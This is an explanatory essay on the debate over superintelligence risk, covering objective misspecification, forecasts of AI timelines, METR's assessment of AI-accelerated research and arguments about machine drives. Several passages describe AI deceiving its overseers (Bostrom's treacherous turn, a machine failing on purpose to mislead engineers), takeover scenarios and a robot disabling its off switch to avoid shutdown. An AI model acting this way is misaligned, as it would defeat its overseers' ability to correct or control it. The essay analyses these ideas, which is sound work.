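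For example, a courier company might use a program to schedule its drivers so that each delivers as many parcels as possible. In a 480-minute shift, a driver who takes 45 minutes of breaks and spends five minutes on each parcel delivers 87. With no breaks and three minutes per parcel, she delivers 160, so the program selects that schedule. But three minutes is enough only if she leaves parcels in the rain instead of waiting for elderly customers to reach the door. Even at five minutes per parcel, the program would remove her lunch break, because each minute of it reduces deliveries by a fifth of a parcel and the objective gives lunch no value.

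The manager can add a rule that protects lunch. The best plan may then sacrifice something else she forgot to mention, such as the speed limit. After enough complaints, the company will probably have a decent set of rules, if the complaints arrive before the damage is permanent.

Russell replies to Brooks that a clever program may well understand the trouble it is causing, but has no reason to avoid it if its objective leaves it out. The courier program could predict to the minute when a hungry driver will faint, and use the prediction only to schedule a replacement.

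Russell therefore blames the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective. He thinks people can't write down everything they value completely and correctly, so making the machine better at pursuing what they did write down makes matters worse. Pinker trusts a culture of safety to catch such failures, but Russell says that "with AI, the standard model is the failure mode." He wants to rebuild the foundations of the field, which would presumably take a long time. His book *Human Compatible* proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction.

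His example from current technology is social media. He says that algorithms designed to get more clicks learned to manipulate people's preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. The effect on democracy is hard to establish, but the companies did choose an objective that left out much of what their users value.

The fairy tales are now dated, however. A chatbot asked to turn everything to gold would probably point out that the user's food would turn to gold too. In the forum discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barak says that researchers no longer really expect models to misunderstand instructions as the monkey's paw does. Soares also thinks a different problem is now more pressing, where developers aim a system at one thing and training leaves it pursuing something slightly different. If he is right, wording instructions more carefully won't help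 much.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Everything so far is compatible with learning from experience, but Wiener already saw a case where people couldn't learn that way. He expected that learning machines might one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because getting enough experience would probably wipe out humanity first, so the programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules in a way that destroyed the country.

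The intelligence explosion that Good expected is another reason the first attempt matters. In LeCun's account, engineers refine each model after studying the previous one. In Good's, machines do that work, and people can rely on it only if the first machine is docile. Good still opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, a sentence that writers who quote him usually leave out, according to Gizmodo.

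*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book, explains how a good safety record could mislead people. In his scenario, driverless vehicles and military robots have accidents at first, and smarter versions have fewer. People conclude from plenty of evidence that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as they make it more capable, so they let it out. Once the system is strong enough to win, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

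A machine that behaves well while it is weak may be pretending, but it could also become dangerous without ever having deceived anyone. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and the sponsor is delighted. Later it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centers of his brain. Its goal has not changed, and for most of its life it had nothing to hide. Bostrom also describes a machine that expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal. It might break down on purpose in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it learn a false lesson and trust the next one more. Investigating the failure, which worked for the Comet, would then do harm.

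Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares give the starkest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide time into Before, when AI cannot kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Researchers can test their methods only Before, but need them to work After. The book's online supplement compares this to testing your co-worker Bob as mock dictator of your town before making him dictator of your country. The townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behavior there would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

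If this is right, LeCun can't assume that engineers will make a superintelligence safe by refining it over decades. Refinement requires people to survive a failure, study it, and still control the next model. Gradual progress would also help less than he hoped, because engineers could learn from weaker versions, but none of those would have had a real opportunity to take over.

The argument does not refute LeCun's claims that safety depends on the design, that nobody has the design yet, and that people build machines and can decide not to. But it makes the claims about design less reassuring. If safety work has to wait for the design, and nobody can repair the finished machine, then all the safety work has to happen after the design exists and before the machine is finished. That could be a few years, or a few months if the company is in a race. LeCun could still be right that little can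 be done sooner, but then the sensible response would be to delay the machine, which he also opposes.

### One shot or many

Barak thinks there will be many versions of Bob. Current ones do short programming tasks. Later ones will do an intern's work, then a senior employee's, and after that one might run a town, and then a province. The bad ending requires every version to seem perfectly helpful until one is put in charge of the whole country. Barak finds it implausible that systems which still fail at other tasks would always succeed at hiding their intentions. He expects a series of failures, each bigger than the last, and writes that if people still end in disaster, they will have "had many shots and missed them all."

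He also objects to the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI becomes dangerous after a final training run of 16 hours on 200,000 chips. He doesn't believe that an alignment method can work one day and fail completely after one more run. He expects there to be intermediate systems, and time to study them, between an AI that matches the best human hacker and one that matches the best national intelligence agency.

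A simple calculation shows where Soares and Barak disagree. Suppose a system is equally likely to be honest or pretending, and an honest system passes every test. If a pretender also passes every test, the chance of pretense is still 50 percent after ten passes. Soares thinks reality is close to this case, because his theory and the optimists' theory both predict that a weak system will behave well. But if a pretender has a one-in-five chance of failing each test, it has about an 11 percent chance of passing ten in a row, and the chance of pretense after ten passes falls to about 10 percent. This is closer to what Barak expects. Neither calculation covers the machine that wants its sponsor to be happy, which can pass every early test honestly.

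Yudkowsky replied to Barak that however gradual progress is, methods that people developed when they could survive a failure must eventually work when they can't. Another participant in the discussion replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of conditions is a reason to ask whether a method will still work, but it doesn't show that the method will probably fail. Barak is right that experience with weaker systems should count for something, but as Yudkowsky says, that experience can't include the case that matters most, in which people wouldn't survive a failure.

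So far, events have partly supported Barak. This summer's break-in at Hugging Face was serious, visible and survivable, as he would have predicted. It's unclear whether developers will learn the right lesson from such failures. Several people in the discussion worry that a company will train away the failures it can see and treat the falling failure rate as progress, even if the failures it can't see remain. Survivable failures can also do lasting damage. Russell points out that between 1991 and 2010 the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl.

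If Barak is right, LeCun's premise about refinement holds after all, but it doesn't justify waiting. People learn from early failures only if they study them, and Barak says that alignment researchers are already studying deception and collusion in current models for this reason. The first of his *Six Thoughts* is that AI safety will not be solved on its own.

### Surviving an unaligned superintelligence

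Barak also argues that a single unaligned superintelligence would not necessarily be fatal, because he thinks the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He gives the example of North Korea, which is poor and isolated today but might have ruled the world if it had existed 200 years ago with its estimated 50 or more nuclear weapons.

In Barak's simplified model, intelligence is a quantity of computing power that people can use for attack, defense, or ordinary business. A superintelligence makes attackers more effective, but other superintelligences do the same for defenders. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing them in many small attacks. He expects the present balance to survive as long as defenders have enough of an advantage.

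LeCun once suggested something similar in a post he marked as not really serious. He wrote that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, people could build a specialized one whose only purpose was to destroy it. Given equal computing power, he argued, the specialized AI would win because the general one would have to devote some of its effort to taking over the world. Muehlhauser accepted that LeCun was joking and didn't respond to the idea, but Barak's version deserves an answer.

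But the defenders must themselves be aligned, and Barak's own condition is that aligned superintelligences dominate unaligned ones. Most of the leading systems would have to do what their owners intend, and the owners would have to be right in believing that they do. Companies that train their systems in similar ways may give them similar faults. Barak accepts that if AI becomes deeply embedded in the economy and all of it turned malicious at once, the damage could extend to extinction, though he thinks that unlikely. His argument therefore still requires most superintelligences to be safe, though not all. He wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety at all times, which is a larger commitment than most people who want to start now have asked for.

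According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares cannot settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. This is a serious criticism of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it claims that building superintelligence would kill everyone. The criticism weakens the case for research much less, because open questions about a possible catastrophe are a good reason to investigate it.

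### Nielsen's obedient machine

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks both sides pay too much attention to escape. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger lies in the power a superintelligence confers, whether or not people keep control of it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a lethal virus. If it obeys, everyone may die even though nobody has lost control of it. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, attracted more than 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons.

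Although developers would train their machine to refuse harmful requests, Nielsen expects armies, open-source groups and others to build versions that don't. He also thinks refusals are cheap to remove. In an experiment he cites, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

More surprisingly, Nielsen claims that alignment research can make things worse. Researchers who worried about safety developed the method of training models on people's preferences. This method made ChatGPT polite enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race to build a superintelligence. He thinks many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

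Nielsen agrees that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, and he expects it to keep working for AI in the short term, but he isn't arguing for delay. After that, the approach depends on institutions keeping up, and experts can be badly wrong about what is coming. For example, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen would have the next researcher work on governance and on defenses outside the AI companies, although he answers "I wish I knew" when he asks himself what exactly people should do instead of alignment.

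Nielsen's objection challenges the priority of control research more strongly than the complaint that it distracts from lost jobs, because he takes extinction seriously. But he also says that control may be helpful and desirable. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who probably needs it to reach the Olympics but will do badly if she trains nothing else. His objection also applies much more to research that improves a product than to MIRI's search for a machine that accepts correction, which has not led to any commercial product.

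Nielsen's view is harder to reconcile with Barak's. Barak expects aligned superintelligences to discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. Nielsen replies that some simple weapons are very hard to defend against, and some may have no defense. If Nielsen is right, someone whose superintelligence does exactly what they ask could destroy the world even if most superintelligences are aligned.

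## How far off superintelligence is

People who predict when superintelligence will arrive often mean different things by the word. One might mean a program that can do an AI researcher's job, and another might mean machines that can do every job, including nursing and roofing. Their predictions may be decades apart even if they agree about how fast AI is improving.

### What would have to arrive

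Kevin Kelly doubts that "superintelligence" describes anything that could exist. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects machines to be uneven like this too. Engineers always have to trade one quality for another, so he thinks a mind that does everything will lose to a specialized mind at each task. After 200 years of industry, he says, no single machine can beat an average person at everything she does with her body.

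Russell's reply about chimpanzees still works, because they have better short-term memory than humans but now depend on human goodwill. Trade-offs also limit software less than they limit machinery. An AI agent doesn't have to play chess better than the best chess program, because it can run that program.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, agrees with Kelly that reducing intelligence to a single number is arbitrary. But it keeps the idea of general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. It predicts that AI will be superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others, and will sometimes combine insight with mistakes that few people would make.

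If so, anyone who waits for a machine that is better than people at *everything* is waiting for it to gain the last ability, which might be something like folding laundry that has little to do with control.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast, which assumed that science would continue without disruption, gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every possible task by 2047 and of every occupation being fully automated by 2116. Both definitions required unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, as VentureBeat explained. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap seems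 to come mostly from what people picture when they read each question.

Vague terms can still be useful. Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at the human level) to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Climbers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but they know to rope themselves together before they reach it. Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, forecasts the arrival of what he calls *transformative AI*, which would be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. Transformative AI could arrive before full superintelligence, and it depends on how much power people give AI as well as on how capable AI is.

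### Ten years of forecasts

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled 193 fellows of the AAAI, the main scientific society for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 more than 25 years, and 20 never. Etzioni considered 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he took this as evidence that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

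One of the 54 was Russell, who did see superintelligence as a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had asked only about timing. Bostrom had also asked highly cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable." In a short response, Etzioni maintained that scientists should judge such risks from data, but he didn't address these points.

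In the 2016 poll, 74 of the 80 fellows did not expect superintelligence before 2041. Their answers may be less biased toward early dates than those in some of the surveys Bostrom used. One group in those surveys, delegates to a conference on AGI, tended to give earlier dates than the other respondents and had a higher response rate (64 percent, against 31 percent overall).

Newer forecasts mostly give earlier dates. The 2047 date in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 13 years earlier than the one in their survey a year before. According to Ord, the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. In July 2026 the site's forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute got a much later date when it surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent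 chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the earliest dates and revises them often. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had already moved his median to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Isshiki's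 *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (roughly, "AGI in 2031, superintelligence in 2034?") gives the new central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. In mid-2026, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier.

Then in November the forecasters moved their dates much earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Everyone in the group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the group, had previously expected the AI researcher in about 2030.

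Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is very worried about it, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's preferences, is more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

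The AI Futures Project added several years to its forecast and then removed most of them within twelve months. This is partly to its credit, since forecasters should update when the evidence changes. But it also shows how much the date depends on a few uncertain inputs, because the most important reason for the November change was one report about one company.

### Tests that models have outgrown

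METR, the nonprofit that wrote the report, is best known for measuring *time horizons*. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes.

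An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the interval is so wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours, so a success or failure on one of them can move the estimate a lot. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. These tasks would barely distinguish a later model with a horizon of 30 hours from one with a horizon of 300.

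The horizon also leaves out cost. METR measures the best a model can do, so it lets the model keep working until more computing stops helping. In an analysis from December 2025, Ord used a METR chart to calculate what different models cost for each hour of human work they replaced. At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. But OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on tasks near the limit of its ability, which it failed half the time. Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high, and all these models are now old. If the pattern holds, though, ordinary businesses will use long-running agents some time after METR first shows that they are possible. METR has since proposed a measure that includes cost, described in The Decoder. An AI company trying to automate its own research might pay more than the human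 price, so cost is a weaker reason to expect delay there.

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions or a stated goal, and the model has to work out what to do by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent. By late July, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent and completed five tasks that no earlier model had solved.

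In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day. They differed because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can see of its earlier moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing that history. The first score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the second for judging what a company can get its model to do. Neither score makes Astra an AGI, and the foundation does not claim it is one.

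Models took a little longer to solve most of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, corrected the problems between those dates, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the increase.

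These results make it hard to argue that progress has stalled. They are much less useful for estimating when superintelligence will arrive, because such tests require tasks whose answers are easy to check, unlike deciding which research question to spend the next two years on.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts of 2027 depend on AI making AI research faster. From August to October 2026, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether it was doing so there, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

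The main evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI has added roughly 70 percent to the old pace and everything else has added roughly 20 percent.

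There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still see one jump and otherwise steady progress.

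The choice of index also matters. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares Anthropic's index with Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics accounts for more of the change at the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's because programming agents are more useful for building better AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. His reason for the redactions is plausible, but they leave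 the public relying on the judgment of a few people for such an important forecast.

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects, estimating in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, and in May it had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in a risk report. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The models in that trial were much weaker, but there is little reason to think people now judge their own speed better.

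Some evidence suggests that agents still can't do the hardest part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Before the experiment, seven of twelve coauthors had expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgment, and only one had expected poor execution. Two papers are too small a sample to settle much, and stronger models have come out since.

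What happens next depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. The word "naive" is important, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a year of progress at the old pace is enough to double the speed of research:

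- If every later doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. The whole series is over within two years of the start.
- If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, each takes a year. Research keeps getting faster, but there is no explosion.
- If each needs four times as much, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four.

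A single doubling is compatible with all three. In 2017 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is famously optimistic about AI, told Kelly that each new level of ability takes exponentially more improvement to reach, which is evidence against the first case. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and isn't confident.

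Kelly also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that thought alone can solve problems. Nobody can cure cancer by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary experiments haven't been done yet. This is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine even after a superintelligence arrives. It is less reassuring about AI research, where companies run experiments on computers they already own.

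### Doubts about language models

LeCun doesn't think any of these trends lead to superintelligence. In September 2026 he was still calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text captures little of the world, and that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through her eyes as an LLM gets from its training text. Since leaving Meta, he has founded a company to develop *world models*, systems that learn to predict what will happen next in a physical situation, including the effects of their own actions. They are meant to predict the features that matter instead of every pixel. Such a system could plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action with the best predicted result.

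If LeCun is right, LLM progress could level off before it reaches anything dangerous. Even then, superintelligence might not be far off, because his own approach might work. Success on ARC-AGI-3 also counts somewhat against him, since a model has to discover how a small world behaves to win, though a real setting such as a kitchen is much more complicated than a simple game.

He has also argued that LLMs are bound to go wrong on long answers. If each piece of text has a 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, and the model never recovers, then 37 percent of answers are still right after 100 pieces and fewer than 1 percent after 500. The assumption that the model can't recover is weak, because agents often notice a failed test and fix their code.

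The time-horizon data can test this roughly. If agents failed at a constant rate, a model that succeeded on half of all 16-hour tasks would succeed on 6 percent of tasks four times as long. Ord once thought a constant rate was the best starting assumption, but he changed his mind in February 2026 after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton modeled the success rate on a task of length $t$ as $0.5^{(t/T)^k}$, where $T$ is the time horizon and $k = 1$ means a constant failure rate. He found that $k$ was about 0.6 for AI agents, which gives 20 percent on the longer tasks. For people it was about 0.37, which would give 31 percent.

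So errors don't ruin long tasks as quickly as LeCun's argument implies, though AI agents' success rates still fall faster than people's as tasks get longer. But the same formula implies that agents are less reliable on short tasks. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, Hamilton's value gives a success rate of 84 percent, whereas a constant failure rate would give 93. Hamilton's value also implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon could handle tasks of only about 50 seconds at 99 percent reliability. METR's own curve fits the data about equally well but puts that figure some 20 times higher, at around a quarter of an hour, and Ord says the data can't show which is right.

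Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, complains mainly that LLMs are unreliable. He thinks they will keep making things up and failing in unfamiliar situations until researchers combine them with systems that reason using explicit rules. The figures for 99 percent partly support him. But an unreliable machine can still speed up research if people or programs can easily check its work. It can also be dangerous, since an attacker can do harm even if it breaks into only one in ten of the computers it targets.

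### Keeping score

In 2018, Brooks made a set of predictions with dates attached. He reviews them publicly every January, without editing the original wording, and intends to continue until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. His category "hemming and hawing" covers technologies that seem to have arrived but secretly depend on human help.

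Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would appear no earlier than 2023, and that the key paper already existed. Both predictions came true, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be LLMs. He did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. His record is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because most of it concerns machines in the physical world and because many of his predictions were that something would not happen before a given year. Such predictions come true whenever technology advances slowly.

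Other sceptics have a mixed record. Kelly wrote that there was "zero evidence" of AI improving exponentially, meaning that its power doubled at some regular interval. METR's time horizons have since doubled at roughly regular intervals for years, though Kelly could answer that a time horizon isn't intelligence. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Later that year he offered a better test, a bet that by 2029 no AI would manage three of five tasks: follow the plot of a film, answer questions reliably about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The bet runs until 2029, but it no longer looks safe to assume that AI will fail at the last task.

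Surveyed researchers may have been too cautious about mathematics as well. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported on 26 November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The claim needs more confirmation than a newsletter report. If the proof holds up, and if one produced with a human partner counts, the forecast was more than twenty years too long.

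Enthusiasts' forecasts have not always been better. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, a period that ends in about a year. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* got a surprising amount right, and according to Astral Codex Ten, two of its clearest mistakes were predicting events too late. He thought AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. The dates he later gave for AI that could replace nearly all remote workers slipped, however, and he then put the chance of the acceleration that occurred in 2026 at only about 4 percent.

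None of these forecasters has a good enough record to justify ignoring the others. People who said a particular ability was far away have often been wrong, especially when the ability could be tested on a computer. Those who expected the whole world to change by a particular year have usually had to push the date back. Both kinds of forecast can be wrong at the same time if AI gets better at tests much faster than it changes everything else.

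### When the spread is the finding

Ord recommends *broad* timelines and thinks it is a mistake to choose between short and long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone who gives a narrow range is assuming that most of them are wrong. Another is that many of these people are very uncertain themselves. When Ord was writing in March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become as good as the top experts at nearly everything, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it would happen after 2050. Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Epoch AI with a reputation for long timelines, had a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work, and his range overlapped a good deal with Kokotajlo's.

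Ord's median estimate for when transformative AI will arrive is 2038. He gives a 10 percent chance that it comes within 3 years and another 10 percent that it takes more than 100. He says a sensible policymaker who heard such a forecast would conclude that the expert had no idea when it would happen, and that this conclusion would summarize the forecast better than the median does.

One could object that Ord gives too much weight to disagreement. Experts who have seen the evidence inside Anthropic may know something the others don't, and his forecast predates METR's report. Those are reasons to move toward the earlier dates, perhaps a long way, but not to narrow the range, since METR's staff are themselves unsure how to interpret what they saw. Even the AI Futures Project's November forecast leaves at least a 35 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will not exist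 before 2028.

Ord argues that officials shouldn't choose whichever date suits them just because experts disagree. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't. Officials also shouldn't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be left. He wants governments and universities to put more effort into the possibility of an early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, because people would be least prepared then.

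He also thinks that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far in this direction. He gives about a one-in-five chance to transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect still has about 80 percent of the expected value it would have had otherwise. The same goes for training students or founding a new field of research. If transformative AI arrives later, the leading companies, governments and technology may be different, so he is wary of plans that depend on the details of the present. Mowshowitz expects things to move much faster but reaches a similar view about planning. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

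The meaning of a "long" timeline has also changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who remembers when it meant that AGI showed no sign of arriving within 30 years, so work on controlling advanced AI was premature. A short timeline then meant 10 to 20 years, and people who held that view said preparation could take a long time and should begin. Many people who now defend long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

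## Whether a capable machine must have drives or emotions

Whether a superintelligence would resist its makers is a separate question from when it will arrive. LeCun thinks it wouldn't unless somebody built the urge into it. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador explained why in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection favored intelligence in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and it built those aims into even the simplest nervous systems. Among primates, intelligence also helped some individuals dominate others. Zador and LeCun think this history leads people to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, but they argue that intelligence doesn't produce that drive any more than horns do. Machines did not evolve, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever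 goals people set.

Zador and LeCun conclude from the behavior of other intelligent animals that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, had made a similar point four years earlier in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015). He wrote that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AI. He compared AI to a Buddha who contemplates without desire, and thought it would be insane to give it desires and the ability to act on them, though developers have since given it the ability to act.

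Zador and LeCun's comparison with animals supports the claim that intelligence doesn't require a drive to dominate, but not the claim that it doesn't require a drive to survive. Every animal they mention tries to stay alive. A female orangutan may have no wish to rule, but she will still run from a tiger. To argue that machines would lack a survival instinct, they rely entirely on the fact that machines did not evolve. That argument works only if evolution is the only way to produce something that acts like a survival instinct.

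### Goals that help with other goals

The usual reply accepts most of what Zador and LeCun say. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Zador and LeCun likewise say that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal. So neither side thinks a machine would start to want power just because it had become intelligent. They disagree about what happens after somebody gives it a goal.

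In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be a subgoal of most goals a machine might have. Bostrom developed the idea, now usually called *instrumental convergence*. The standard list of instrumental goals also includes acquiring resources, becoming more capable and preventing changes to the machine's final goal. A machine whose goal is to forecast the weather will make fewer forecasts if somebody gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change even though it has no instincts.

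Russell's example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but it can prevent this by disabling the switch. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the chance that she switches the robot off is 1 percent, and disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 0.001. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.999 if it disables it. A robot that maximizes its reward will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear or ambition.

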